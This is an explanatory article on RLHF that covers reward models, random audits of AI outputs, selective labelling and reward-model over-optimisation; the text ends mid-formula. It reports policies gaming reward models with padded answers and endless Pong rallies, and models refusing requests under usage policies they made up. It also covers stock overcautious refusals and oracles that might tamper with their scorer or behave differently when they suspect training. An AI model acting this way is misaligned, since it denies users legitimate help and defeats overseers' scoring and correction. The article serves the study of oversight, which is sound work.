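# What happens to human feedback when AI systems predict human judgments instead of asking for them

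## How a prediction comes to stand in for a human judgment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for what they want, such as a tactful letter or a clear explanation. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into three steps. First, people judge a limited number of outputs. Next, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. Finally, developers train the system itself, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. ChatGPT made the method widely known, and most chatbots since have been trained with some version of it.

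A human label is a judgment that a person gave on a particular output, such as a score or a choice between two answers. A predicted judgment is a model's estimate of the judgment a person would give, which developers use instead of asking someone. Developers use human labels to build this model, and it then provides nearly all of the feedback that the policy receives during training.

### One answer's path through training

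Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives an example prompt that will serve here. A museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on the mysteries of the ancient world, each from a different culture and period. During training the policy writes several answers to this prompt. A predictor reads each one and returns a number, and the training algorithm compares the numbers. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, turns each score into an "advantage" over the other answers to the same prompt:

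advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four answers score 7, 5, 5 and 3, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The best answer gets an advantage of +1.4, the worst gets −1.4, and the two in the middle get zero. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the word choices in the best answer more likely and those in the worst less likely. The standard recipe also includes a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting version. The process then repeats with another prompt and the slightly changed policy.

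No person has read any of the four answers when the policy changes in response to their scores, and a 7 has the same effect whether or not the answer deserved it. Somebody may read one later if a developer pulls it out for checking or a user complains about something similar.

### Fitting a reward model to human choices

To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They take a language model, fit it with an output layer that gives a single number for a whole answer, and adjust it until the answers that people chose tend to get the higher numbers. The usual link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

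P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a person would choose A 73% of the time. The fitting procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. After a choice of B, the procedure narrows the gap between the two scores. Developers repeat this over thousands of comparisons.

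Each prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A reward model can therefore rank two bad answers correctly without its scores showing that both are bad.

The formula also hides disagreement. Casper and colleagues note that the usual framework assumes a human whose wishes fit a single reward function, but in practice the labels come from many raters with different tastes. A prediction of 73% might mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that roughly a quarter of people firmly prefer B. In either case, the policy is trained on the same scores, 2 for A and 1 for B.

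The harder problem is scoring answers unlike the labelled examples. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF Deciphered* that accurate reward models would need an impractical amount of feedback, and that models fitted to the small amount available give such answers wrong scores. Policy training consists almost entirely of new answers, so it can end in over-optimisation, where the predicted score keeps rising after the true human score has begun to fall.

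### AI judges and written criteria

An AI judge is a language model that grades outputs by following written instructions. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, which require the model to compare two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard their length and order, and finish with a verdict for one side or a tie. The judge can be used before anyone has labelled any answers. Its standards come from the instructions and its earlier training.

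Many developers now write the instructions as a rubric, a list of separate criteria for a given prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, express the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here each s is the judge's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. The rubric for the museum prompt has ten items. One requires exactly five distinct artefacts, and another requires language that stimulates curiosity. If the artefact count had a weight of 3 and the language a weight of 1, a dull answer with five artefacts would earn 3 points on these two items, while an answer that stimulates curiosity but has six artefacts would earn 1.

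A reward model's standard is spread across thousands of examples, so nobody can read it directly. A rubric makes oversight easier because it is plain text, which a critic can inspect and a developer can rewrite in an afternoon. But a rubric's author usually decides what a good answer should contain before seeing the answers. The author can require a short historical description of every artefact, for example, without having read one and noticed that the policy invented it. Often no person writes the criteria, because developers commonly prompt a language model to draft a rubric for each training prompt.

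The kinds overlap in practice. Some developers train an AI judge on human choices, much as they would a reward model, and call the result a generative reward model because it writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI preference data is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce a bias that every label shares.

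### How far current training relies on predictions

Some tasks need no prediction of human opinion, because a program can check the answer by running the code or comparing the final number with the correct one. Developers have moved much of their reinforcement learning to such tasks since 2024. They use predicted judgments for the rest, including writing, advice, conversation and long reports.

The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes using rule-based and model-based checkers for checkable tasks and a generative reward model, trained on preference pairs, for the rest. For research reports, an AI judge marks each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, reward models that output only a score, and generative reward models. It reports that the score-only models were efficient but easier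 for the model being trained to exploit, while the generative ones were more robust but less consistent. It also used answers written by human experts as examples of style, because training on machine-written answers alone tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose. These experts demonstrate good work but do not have to judge what the model wrote.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for hard-to-check tasks and had the model it was training judge answers using rubrics. It trained the model to answer and judge at the same time, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Because the same network does both, a blind spot in one role is likely to appear in the other.

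Developers still use human preference data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that labelling services and paid contractors supplied some of the training data for Claude 4. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning, which could include preferences from people, a model or both. Lambert concludes that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data and that the industry still regards human data as a substantial competitive advantage. The price difference creates clear pressure to use AI feedback instead. Lambert's book puts one human preference at a dollar or more in 2026, and one from an AI model at less than a cent.

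### What substitution does to the human labels

As an illustration, a developer might buy 20,000 human labels, each on a single answer, and then train a policy on 5 million answers scored by a model that predicts human judgments. People would have judged at most 0.4% of those 5 million answers, or 0.8% if each label compared two answers. The real share is usually lower because people normally label an earlier model's answers before the run begins. If none of those answers come up during the run and no one labels new ones along the way, the share is zero.

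Published runs reach this scale. The search agent in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) needed about 300,000 grading calls for a short run of 200 steps. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024. A judge graded every answer, so a full run took at least 1.2 million grades. Their reasoning judges used as many machines as the policy training.

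As predictions replace human judgments, people label a smaller share of the outputs and miss more of the rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, the illustrative run contains about 500 dangerous answers, but people who label 20,000 randomly chosen answers would find two on average. Two examples are too few to train a predictor to recognize the danger, and an overseer could easily dismiss them as flukes.

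The selection of cases that people label also becomes uneven. Casper and colleagues recommend a mix that resembles real use, with extra examples that are difficult for the reward model, but they observe that in practice the labeled conversations may not match any particular distribution well. A developer with a small budget has good reason to send people the cases where the predictor seems unsure. People then don't see the answers on which it is confident but wrong, and how often they disagree with it on the selected cases is a poor guide to how often they would disagree elsewhere.

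The labels also get older. Each describes an answer that a past version of the policy wrote, for the tasks and standards of that time. The policy changes at every training step, and users' requests and expectations change too. Staleness is the resulting loss of accuracy in the predictor. It makes oversight harder because a stale predictor's scores look just like those of an up-to-date one.

### Labels for training and labels for measurement

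Developers use human labels both to train a predictor and to measure its accuracy. Training needs informative cases, such as close calls and unfamiliar kinds of answer, and it does little harm if these are unrepresentative. Measuring accuracy requires cases that represent everything the policy produced. The simplest way to get them is an audit sample, a set of outputs chosen at random, with a known probability, for people to label regardless of the predictor's judgments. A predictor tends to agree with the labels it was trained on, so that agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy on other cases.

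A rising reward score during training cannot establish that a model has really improved. The search-agent study notes that its own rising reward curve shows the policy fitting the reward model, and that evidence of real improvement has to come from a separate judge. Chaudhari and colleagues add that even when people both provide the training feedback and evaluate the finished model, the standards can differ because they may not be the same people.

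A predictor can also do well on a fixed test set and still be a poor one to train against. Liu and colleagues compared judges that reason at length before scoring with judges that give a score directly. Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap between the two kinds in how well they agreed with a reference judge on 738 test examples. But they produced very different policies when used in training, and the policies trained against the direct scorers soon learned to get high scores for answers that the reference judge marked down. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise reports that the most accurate judge on a static test is not necessarily the best one to train against. Measuring a predictor's accuracy therefore requires labels on what the current policy writes, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the predictor scores wrongly, and an old test set may contain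 none of them.

Much of the recent research also uses AI to measure results. In *Rubricon* (2026), a study of machine-written rubrics, the researchers trained a model on 1,204 health prompts and tested it on 500 others using rubrics written by human experts. The experts' criteria were independent of the training reward, but the same AI model graded the answers in both training and testing, so any tendency to misread them could affect both. Liu and colleagues also used an AI model as their reference judge, so that they could run a controlled experiment. Some of the models they trained earned very high marks from it by refusing the user's request, citing a usage policy they had made up, and declaring the refusal appropriate. The researchers discovered this by reading the answers, since it was not visible in the scores.

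## Which cases people are still asked about

A developer who can pay for human labels on only a small share of outputs needs a rule for choosing which outputs people label. The choice matters because people can't correct kinds of output they never see. The simplest rule is to choose at random, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made a well-known argument for it.

### Consulting a person at random

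In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes an automated system that acts on predictions of a person's judgments and rarely asks for the judgments themselves. Whenever the system needs feedback on a decision, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. A person receives the relevant context and gives a judgment only if the coin comes up heads. Whatever the result, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin had come up heads. The person's actual judgment can arrive long after the decision, since its main use is to give the predictor something concrete to predict.

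Christiano's example is a system that trades assets. A rule such as "buy whatever will cost more tomorrow" could lead it to buy an asset that turns out to be frozen, or one that causes a legal or political problem. A good predictor of human judgments could anticipate that a person would object, even if nobody had written a rule for the case. Because people see so few decisions, they can spend hours on one that the machine made in seconds, so the predictor learns to predict careful judgments instead of hurried ones.

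Christiano gives two reasons not to let the chance of asking people fall to zero. The first is that people who are never consulted may forget how to do the job, though he considers this a weak requirement, since one person could oversee thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day. The second is that the predictor needs data. A sophisticated predictor might need very little, just as anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weak predictor may need regular answers from the actual overseer, though many similar systems could share those answers.

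The protection depends on how good the predictor is. Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, every failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake the person would have made too. A system with a weak predictor will make errors that a human supervisor would have caught.

Ordinary reward-model training has no such coin flip, so a person sees an answer the policy writes during the run only if the developer adds an audit.

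### What the coin guarantees

Christiano explains why the coin matters in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. A system that learns only from older labels can go wrong if the world changes, or if it picks up an accidental pattern in the training data that doesn't hold in use. Under random oversight, any live case may become a training case, and the coin falls only after the system has made its decision. If the coin is independent of everything about the case, then

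P(case and decision, given that a person labels it) = P(case and decision)

The expected error rate is therefore the same on the labelled cases as on all cases from the same period. A system could behave well on labelled cases and badly on the rest only if it could predict the coin flip. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee, but he expects it to be overkill in most applications and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick their training cases. He values the scheme as a limiting case, which suggests that a robust solution that takes fairly few resources exists even for very capable systems.

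*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) explains what the guarantee requires. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions, and a counterfactual oracle learns only from episodes where nobody acts on its answer.

- **The system can't predict the coin.** If a developer audits only short conversations, for example, good behaviour in short conversations is no evidence about long ones.
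- **The prediction doesn't influence the label.** A reviewer who sees an AI judge's score of 9 out of 10 before giving their own may drift towards it, and the prediction then helps to make itself come true. For the same reason, the proposal in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* separates training episodes, in which only a secure automated scorer reads the output, from episodes in which people use the output and no learning takes place.
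- **Learning continues.** The system can then adjust when its cases change, although Dai warns that it might perform very badly in the meantime.

The discussion below Dai's post concentrates on whether a capable system would respect the second condition. Alex Turner objected that the scoring happens on a physical machine, which the oracle might be able to influence. Even if that machine were hard to hack, developers would still be running a system that looks for ways to harm them. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard method of training by small corrections, doesn't optimise for hacking the scorer. He considered the concern part of "inner alignment", the problem of whether a trained model ends up pursuing the goal it was trained on. Dai then explained that a model that tries to match the human label and a model that tries to get a good score from the machine behave identically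 until one of them tampers with the machine, so developers can't use labels to tell them apart beforehand, however many they collect. Dai later added that even a model trying to match the label might do so by changing the label.

Another commenter, Ofer, worried that a model might accept a worse prediction now to make later ones easier. Ofer's example was a training method that scrambles the whole network after any failure, which leaves only models that arrange to succeed in every future episode. Dai answered that gradient descent corrects the model on one episode at a time and should push it away from such behaviour. Ofer agreed, but thought the problem could still arise with evolutionary algorithms. The commenter evhub suggested that ordinary training could also produce far-sighted models if they are simpler or easier to find. Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to converge,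 at least roughly, on performance within a single episode. That describes what the training algorithm optimises, so it doesn't fully answer evhub's concern about the goal the resulting model might have.

Some of the unsolved problems Dai lists are exotic, such as an oracle that predicts a hostile power will take control of its training signal. Another, which applies to any reward model, is that a predictor that can only approximate human judgment may behave as if it had somewhat different values. Having people label a random sample of cases can show how often the predictor disagrees with them, if the disagreements are common enough to appear in the sample.

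### Failures too rare to sample

The guarantee concerns averages, and a fair sample can easily contain no example of a rare failure. Suppose a system makes 10 million decisions under a 0.001% coin, so that people label about 100 of them. If ten of the 10 million decisions are serious failures, the chance that a person sees at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01%

Suppose ten of 10 million cases are failures, and each case has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being sent to a person. People would label about 100 cases, and those labels would almost certainly include none of the failures. At that sampling rate, 100,000 failures occur on average for each one that reaches a person, whatever the failure rate. For an even chance of catching at least one of the ten, people would have to label about 6.7% of the cases, or some 670,000.

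Random checks can also miss rare failures. If one output in 1,000 were bad, 3,000 random checks would find nothing about 5% of the time. A developer who finds no failures in 3,000 checks can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million decisions could include 10,000 failures. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million checks with no failures found, all by people able to recognise the failure.

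Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* makes the resulting condition explicit. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can then keep retraining on the decisions that actually arise and absorb the cost of mistakes while the system adapts. The formal goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acted as intended, to the order of

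ρ × k × √T

T is the number of decisions, k is the number of decisions made before training can catch up with new data, and ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause. Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles the limit, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. But if a single decision can do irreparable damage, ρ makes the limit too large to be useful.

People can judge situations that have never occurred to help prevent failures that must not happen even once. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a game in which an adversary invents a situation, the system responds, and a judge decides whether the response would be catastrophic. Developers add every catastrophe to the training data and repeat the game until the adversary fails to cause another in a set number of attempts. This uses human attention far more efficiently than waiting for random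 selection to pick out a catastrophe. But it can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how often the adversary's situations would come up in real use.

Such a search can also miss failures. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may try inputs the developer's testers never considered, or may search for harmful ones with more resources than the testers. An intelligent system might also avoid acting catastrophically when it suspects it is in training. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, argued for examining a model's internals to estimate probabilities too small for random sampling to detect. The experiments used language models with only one to four layers, so the approach remains a research direction for large models.

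### When the predictor picks the cases

Few review teams choose cases only at random, because when most outputs are good, a random sample contains few bad ones. Reviewers more often see outputs that the predictor flags or scores with low confidence, or that users complain about. Researchers call the result selective labels, meaning that whether anyone learns the right answer for a case depends on an earlier decision or on the case itself.

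Checking only the flagged cases can make a poor predictor look good. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the remote postings, but it would have passed the usual check, which is to read the postings flagged as remote and count the mistakes. It seemed to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs, and most of those turned out to be remote.

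The model tended to miss long postings that mentioned remote work once and to catch short ones that announced it at the top. The long postings were for better-paid jobs. Within comparable groups, the remote jobs the model missed paid about 8% more than those it caught. An analyst who relied on the model's labels would have understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Labelling ten times as many postings with the same model would not have helped, because it would have kept making the same kind of mistake. Similarly, an AI judge that screens for harmful answers could be right about the answers it flags but tend to miss long ones in which the harmful part is brief.

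Finding misses takes more work than finding false alarms, because the misses are spread among the many cases the predictor didn't flag. In the largest unflagged group of Farahat's audit, one reading could stand for 300 postings. Farahat also recommends that auditors work without seeing the outcome under study. When one reader could see the salaries, that reader's decisions about which jobs were remote tracked pay about three times as steeply as in a blind reading. Farahat calls the difference suggestive, not conclusive, but it is a reason to hide an AI judge's score from the person checking it.

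Sending people the uncertain cases tends to make a predictor look worse than it is. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a model that was right 75% of the time. Its measured accuracy was 63% when most of the labels came from cases close to its decision boundary, and 85% when most came from easy cases.

Corbin and colleagues then tested the effect on hospital records, with models that advise doctors to skip blood tests whose results are predictable. A skipped test produces no result, so a working model removes its own easiest cases from the data. In the simulated deployment, measured performance fell as much as 20% below actual performance, which they warn could lead a hospital to scrap a useful tool.

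User complaints are the hardest to correct for, because the chance of a label then depends on how good the answer was. In another of Corbin and colleagues' simulations, cases with the condition were twice as likely to be labeled as cases without it. The model's alarms appeared to be correct 86% of the time, but the true figure was 75%. The researchers could correct this because they had set the labeling odds themselves. Nobody knows how likely users are to report a bad answer, and they are presumably less likely to report a confident factual error than an insult.

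Buying more labels does not cure biased selection, and it can make matters worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, consider a choice between two predictors, one of which is better by a margin Δ. If the selection of cases shifts the comparison by b, and single comparisons vary with standard deviation σ, then the chance of choosing the worse predictor after m labels is

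Φ(−√m × (Δ + b) ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the better predictor leads by 2 percentage points, the selection favours its rival by 3, and σ is 50 points. With 100 labels, the developer chooses the worse predictor about 58% of the time. With 10,000 labels, that rises to about 98%.

### Weighting the cases that people did see

A developer who knows each case's chance of being labelled can correct much of this distortion with inverse-propensity weighting. This method weights each labelled case by one divided by that chance, so a case that had a 1% chance counts as 100 cases.

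Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs. An AI judge flags 5,000 of them, and people review all of those and find that 4,000 are bad. The other 95,000 pass, and 950 of them are also bad, though nobody knows this yet. The developer has people audit a random 1% of the outputs that passed.

| | Outputs | Truly bad | Labelled by people | Bad ones found | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
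| Flagged | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| Passed | 95,000 | 950 | 950 | about 9.5 | 100 | 950 |

The miss rate is the share of all bad outputs that the judge let through. Counting every label equally gives 9.5 ÷ 4,009.5, or about 0.24%. Applying the weights to the same labels gives 950 ÷ 4,950, or about 19%, which is the true figure. The unweighted estimate therefore understates the judge's miss rate by a factor of about 80.

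The weighted estimate is right on average but imprecise, because it depends on a few audited failures. An audit that happened to find six bad outputs would put the miss rate at 13%, and one that found thirteen would put it at about 25%. Lowering the audit rate raises the weights and makes the estimate vary more. Corbin and colleagues saw the same thing in their hospital simulation, where they corrected the estimates by withholding the model's advice at random 5% of the time and giving those cases a weight of 20. The corrected estimates matched the true performance on average, but they became more erratic as the withholding rate approached zero. At zero the method fails, because no weight can compensate for cases that had no chance of being chosen.

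The same weights can steer a review process while it runs. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, send people every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold and spot-check the rest with a small probability γ. The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape review near a target α. Each time a person finds an error, the threshold moves by

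η × (1 − π − α) ÷ π

where π is the chance that this decision had of being reviewed and η sets the step size. Take a target of 10%, a spot-check rate of 1% and a step size of 0.001. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.089, so people review many more cases. An error found among the low-confidence cases lowers it by 0.0001. It therefore takes 890 errors of the low-confidence sort to cancel one from a spot check. That is the right balance, since one spot-checked error implies about 99 others that escaped, and 99 out of 990 is 10%.

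Gibbs and colleagues prove that this rule works however the errors arise and however poor the confidence scores are. The gap between the actual share of escaped errors and the target is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) ÷ n

where n is the expected number of errors. With the settings above, that is 1,100 ÷ n. After 110,000 errors the gap is at most one percentage point. After 1,100 errors the limit is 100 points, which is no guarantee at all. As with Christiano's coin, the assurance is weakest where failures are rare. The proof also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error, which is a strong assumption for outputs that are wrong but look right.

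### Pinterest's review system

*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes PinSieve, a content-review system at Pinterest. Lightweight models first settle the easy items. A model that reads both images and text then scores the ambiguous ones for one type of low quality. Items below a threshold pass automatically. People review the items above it and audit some of those that passed. For each item, the system stores the score, the threshold, the model version, whether any label came from a review or an audit, and the probability of an audit, which is needed to calculate the weights later.

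In production, the share of ambiguous items that passed automatically rose from 20.48% under the previous system to 41.99%, which roughly doubled the share that people see only through audits. Review productivity rose by 25.7%, and costs fell by 16.2%. An estimated 13.18% of the low-quality items in this stream still got through, slightly less than before.

Pinterest calculates the miss rate with the weighted formula from the example above, but caps extreme weights. Capping makes the estimate steadier but can make it too low. If the developer in the example had capped the weight of 100 at 50, the estimated miss rate would have been about 11% instead of 19%. Gao and colleagues don't publish the cap, the audit rate, or a margin of error, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the 13.18% estimate is.

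The researchers also compared ways of updating the model in a separate offline test on six months of stored data, so these figures do not describe the live service. Each month they retrained the model on 50,000 labelled items and tested it on the following month's items, automatically passing the half with the lowest scores. A model that was never updated missed 21.69% of low-quality items on average. Retraining on a representative random sample reduced this to 17.73%. Pinterest's own method, which added recent and uncertain items but kept the batch close to the mix of live traffic, reduced it to 13.29%.

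The researchers also tried training heavily on the model's known mistakes. In the final month, the model trained this way missed 71.92% of low-quality items, compared with 15.56% for random selection. Gao and colleagues attribute this to people having labelled nearly everything above the threshold and little below it, which made the known mistakes unrepresentative of all the model's mistakes.

### Groups that never enter the data

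Pinterest's passed items can still come up in an audit. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) study what they call censoring, where some cases have no chance of being checked. For example, a lender finds out whether applicants repay only by lending to them. If its model rejects everyone in some group, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid, so retraining on its own records can't correct the model if it was wrong about them.

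The lender can't see the problem in its own figures. In one simulation, a group made up 15% of applicants, and the initial data left out every member of the group who would have repaid. Over twelve rounds of lending and retraining, the model approved none of them. A model that started with representative data approved 58.6%. The researchers measured quality by the chance that a model ranks a good borrower above a bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On its own records, the model that started with incomplete data scored 0.795, slightly better than the representative model's 0.779. On an unbiased sample of applicants, it scored 0.671, while the representative model scored 0.777.

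When the lender approved 1% of rejected applicants at random, the model's true score rose to 0.738. Random approvals take much longer to reach smaller groups. If a group makes up 1% of rejected applicants, Chien and colleagues calculate that a lender approving 1% of rejections at random will wait about 100 periods for a single example from that group, and one example is too few to change the model. Their figure fits a lender that rejects about 100 people per period. A larger lender would wait fewer periods, but at any size, only one rejection in 10,000 yields a label from the group on average.

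AI developers have the same problem. If one passed output in 1,000 is in a particular minority language, a 1% audit of 95,000 passed outputs would include about one of them. A developer who knows about the group can audit it at a higher rate and use the weights to keep the overall estimate correct, but this doesn't help with a group that nobody has thought to define.

Exploration is also easier to justify for AI outputs than for loans. Chien and colleagues point out that people who get a loan at random may default and damage their credit, and that random lending would treat identical applicants differently. Asking a person to read one more chatbot answer mostly just takes up their time, and a reviewer can judge a risky action without anyone carrying it out.

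Whether it is worth continuing to explore depends partly on how far ahead the decision-maker looks. Dennis Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, analyses a simplified case in which a lender's applicants all have the same unknown chance of repaying. If the lender values future income less than present income, its best policy can be to stop lending after enough bad results. Its estimate of the repayment rate then stops changing, even if the bad results were only bad luck. If the lender cares only about its average return over an unlimited future, the best policy always keeps some chance of approving the next applicant. Wei's model assumes that the true repayment rate never changes. A developer whose AI system changes at every training step has an additional reason to keep asking people, because an estimate of the system's failures that was correct last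 month may be wrong now.

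## How a reward model goes stale as the policy changes

A fixed reward model can become less accurate during a training run because the policy gradually stops producing the kinds of answers that people labelled.

### A worked case: length and quality

Suppose people label answers of 100 to 300 words, and longer answers in that range are better because they cover more of the question. The reward model learns to give each answer a score equal to its length in hundreds of words. True quality follows the same rule up to 300 words, then falls by one point for every extra 100 words of padding.

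| Length in words | Predicted score | True quality | Did people label answers this long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 400 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 500 | 5 | 1 | No |

Early in training, the policy answers a prompt four times, in 150, 200, 250 and 300 words. Group relative policy optimisation correctly gives the longest answer, which is the best of the four, an advantage of about +1.3. The policy shifts towards longer answers, and some steps later its four answers are 250, 300, 350 and 400 words long. The longest again gets +1.3, but the true qualities are now 2.5, 3, 2.5 and 2, so the algorithm reinforces the worst answer most. At 500 words, the reward model predicts a score of 5, but the true score is 1, no better than the shortest answers people labelled.

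Labels from the old range can't reveal the problem, because "longer is always better" and "longer is better up to 300 words" make the same prediction about every labelled pair. The reward model would get a perfect score on a held-out test from that range. Another 100,000 labels from it would not help, but a few comparisons between 300-word and 500-word answers would.

The length example comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which describes policies that wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better.

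### Why training finds the reward model's errors

Training favours the answers that score highest, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Training therefore selects overrated answers far more often than a person would find them by reading outputs at random. Errors in the other direction don't balance this out, because when the reward model underrates a good answer, training makes that answer less likely.

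The effect is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Suppose the starting policy writes a 500-word answer one time in 100 and otherwise stays within 300 words. A random reader sees an overrated answer 1% of the time. A system that keeps the best of 100 delivers one whenever at least one turns up, which happens with probability

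1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection at every step, each time starting from the previous step's result, so it can reach 600- or 700-word answers that the starting policy would almost never have written.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton separate two ways in which this selection goes wrong. One is plain noise. If the predicted score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

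expected gain in quality = gain in predicted score × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When the reward model's random errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Results then fall short of the prediction, but more optimisation still helps. The other kind of error comes from a pattern that holds among the labelled answers but breaks down beyond them, as length does in the worked case. This error can lower quality while the predicted score rises, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect it to be the main cause of the declines they measured.

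### Endless rallies in Pong

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people compare video clips one or two seconds long. A reward model learned from these comparisons while the agent trained against it, and people continued to compare new clips of the agent's current behaviour.

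Christiano and colleagues then tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning, and the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. They explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips did not cover. They concluded that human feedback has to continue during training.

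In this test, a program compared the clips using the game's real score, so every label was correct and careless or inconsistent raters cannot explain the failure. But the Atari results average only three runs, and the endless rallies appeared in some of them, so the test shows that the failure can happen and gives little idea of how often.

### Unreliable scores at the top of the range

Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a related weakness in reward models for chat assistants. The models were less well calibrated at high scores, so when they scored one good answer far above another, their predicted probabilities were a less reliable guide to which answer people chose. Policy training pushes answers into this high-scoring range.

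To study the problem without paying for new labels, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) split the human comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. The researchers trained policies against one model and used the other only to check them. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the first kept giving higher scores than the second, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors peculiar to the first. Larger reward models were more robust. The researchers acknowledge that this check can miss errors the two models share, because both halves came from the same pool. In the worked case above, for example, both models would give the 500-word answer a 5.

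The reward model also agreed with people less often when the answers were better. It agreed on 74% of comparisons between answers from the basic models, 70% between answers chosen by best-of-n selection, and 67% between answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. This was the final reward model, whose training data included all three kinds of comparison, so fresh labels had not eliminated the drop in agreement.

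A reward model trained on too few examples of excellent replies can push a policy toward overcautious ones. In an earlier version of the assistant, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending professional help whenever users expressed displeasure. When collecting data on harmful conversations, the researchers had asked people to pick the *more* harmful of two answers, so the labels showed what to avoid but contained little about what an excellent reply to a difficult request looks like. Refusals and stock advice earned very high scores, and the policies learned to give them.

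Gaps between predicted and human scores can also have causes other than over-optimisation. The reward model overestimated how much people would prefer the trained policies, and the researchers traced a significant part of this error to how the conversations were produced. During training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had begun, whereas in the human tests the competing models wrote every reply.

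### The over-optimisation curves

Measuring how far true quality falls takes many labels, because developers need an accurate human score at many points in many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the gold score at every stage.

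They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting policy. It is zero at the start and grows during training. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score R followed two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

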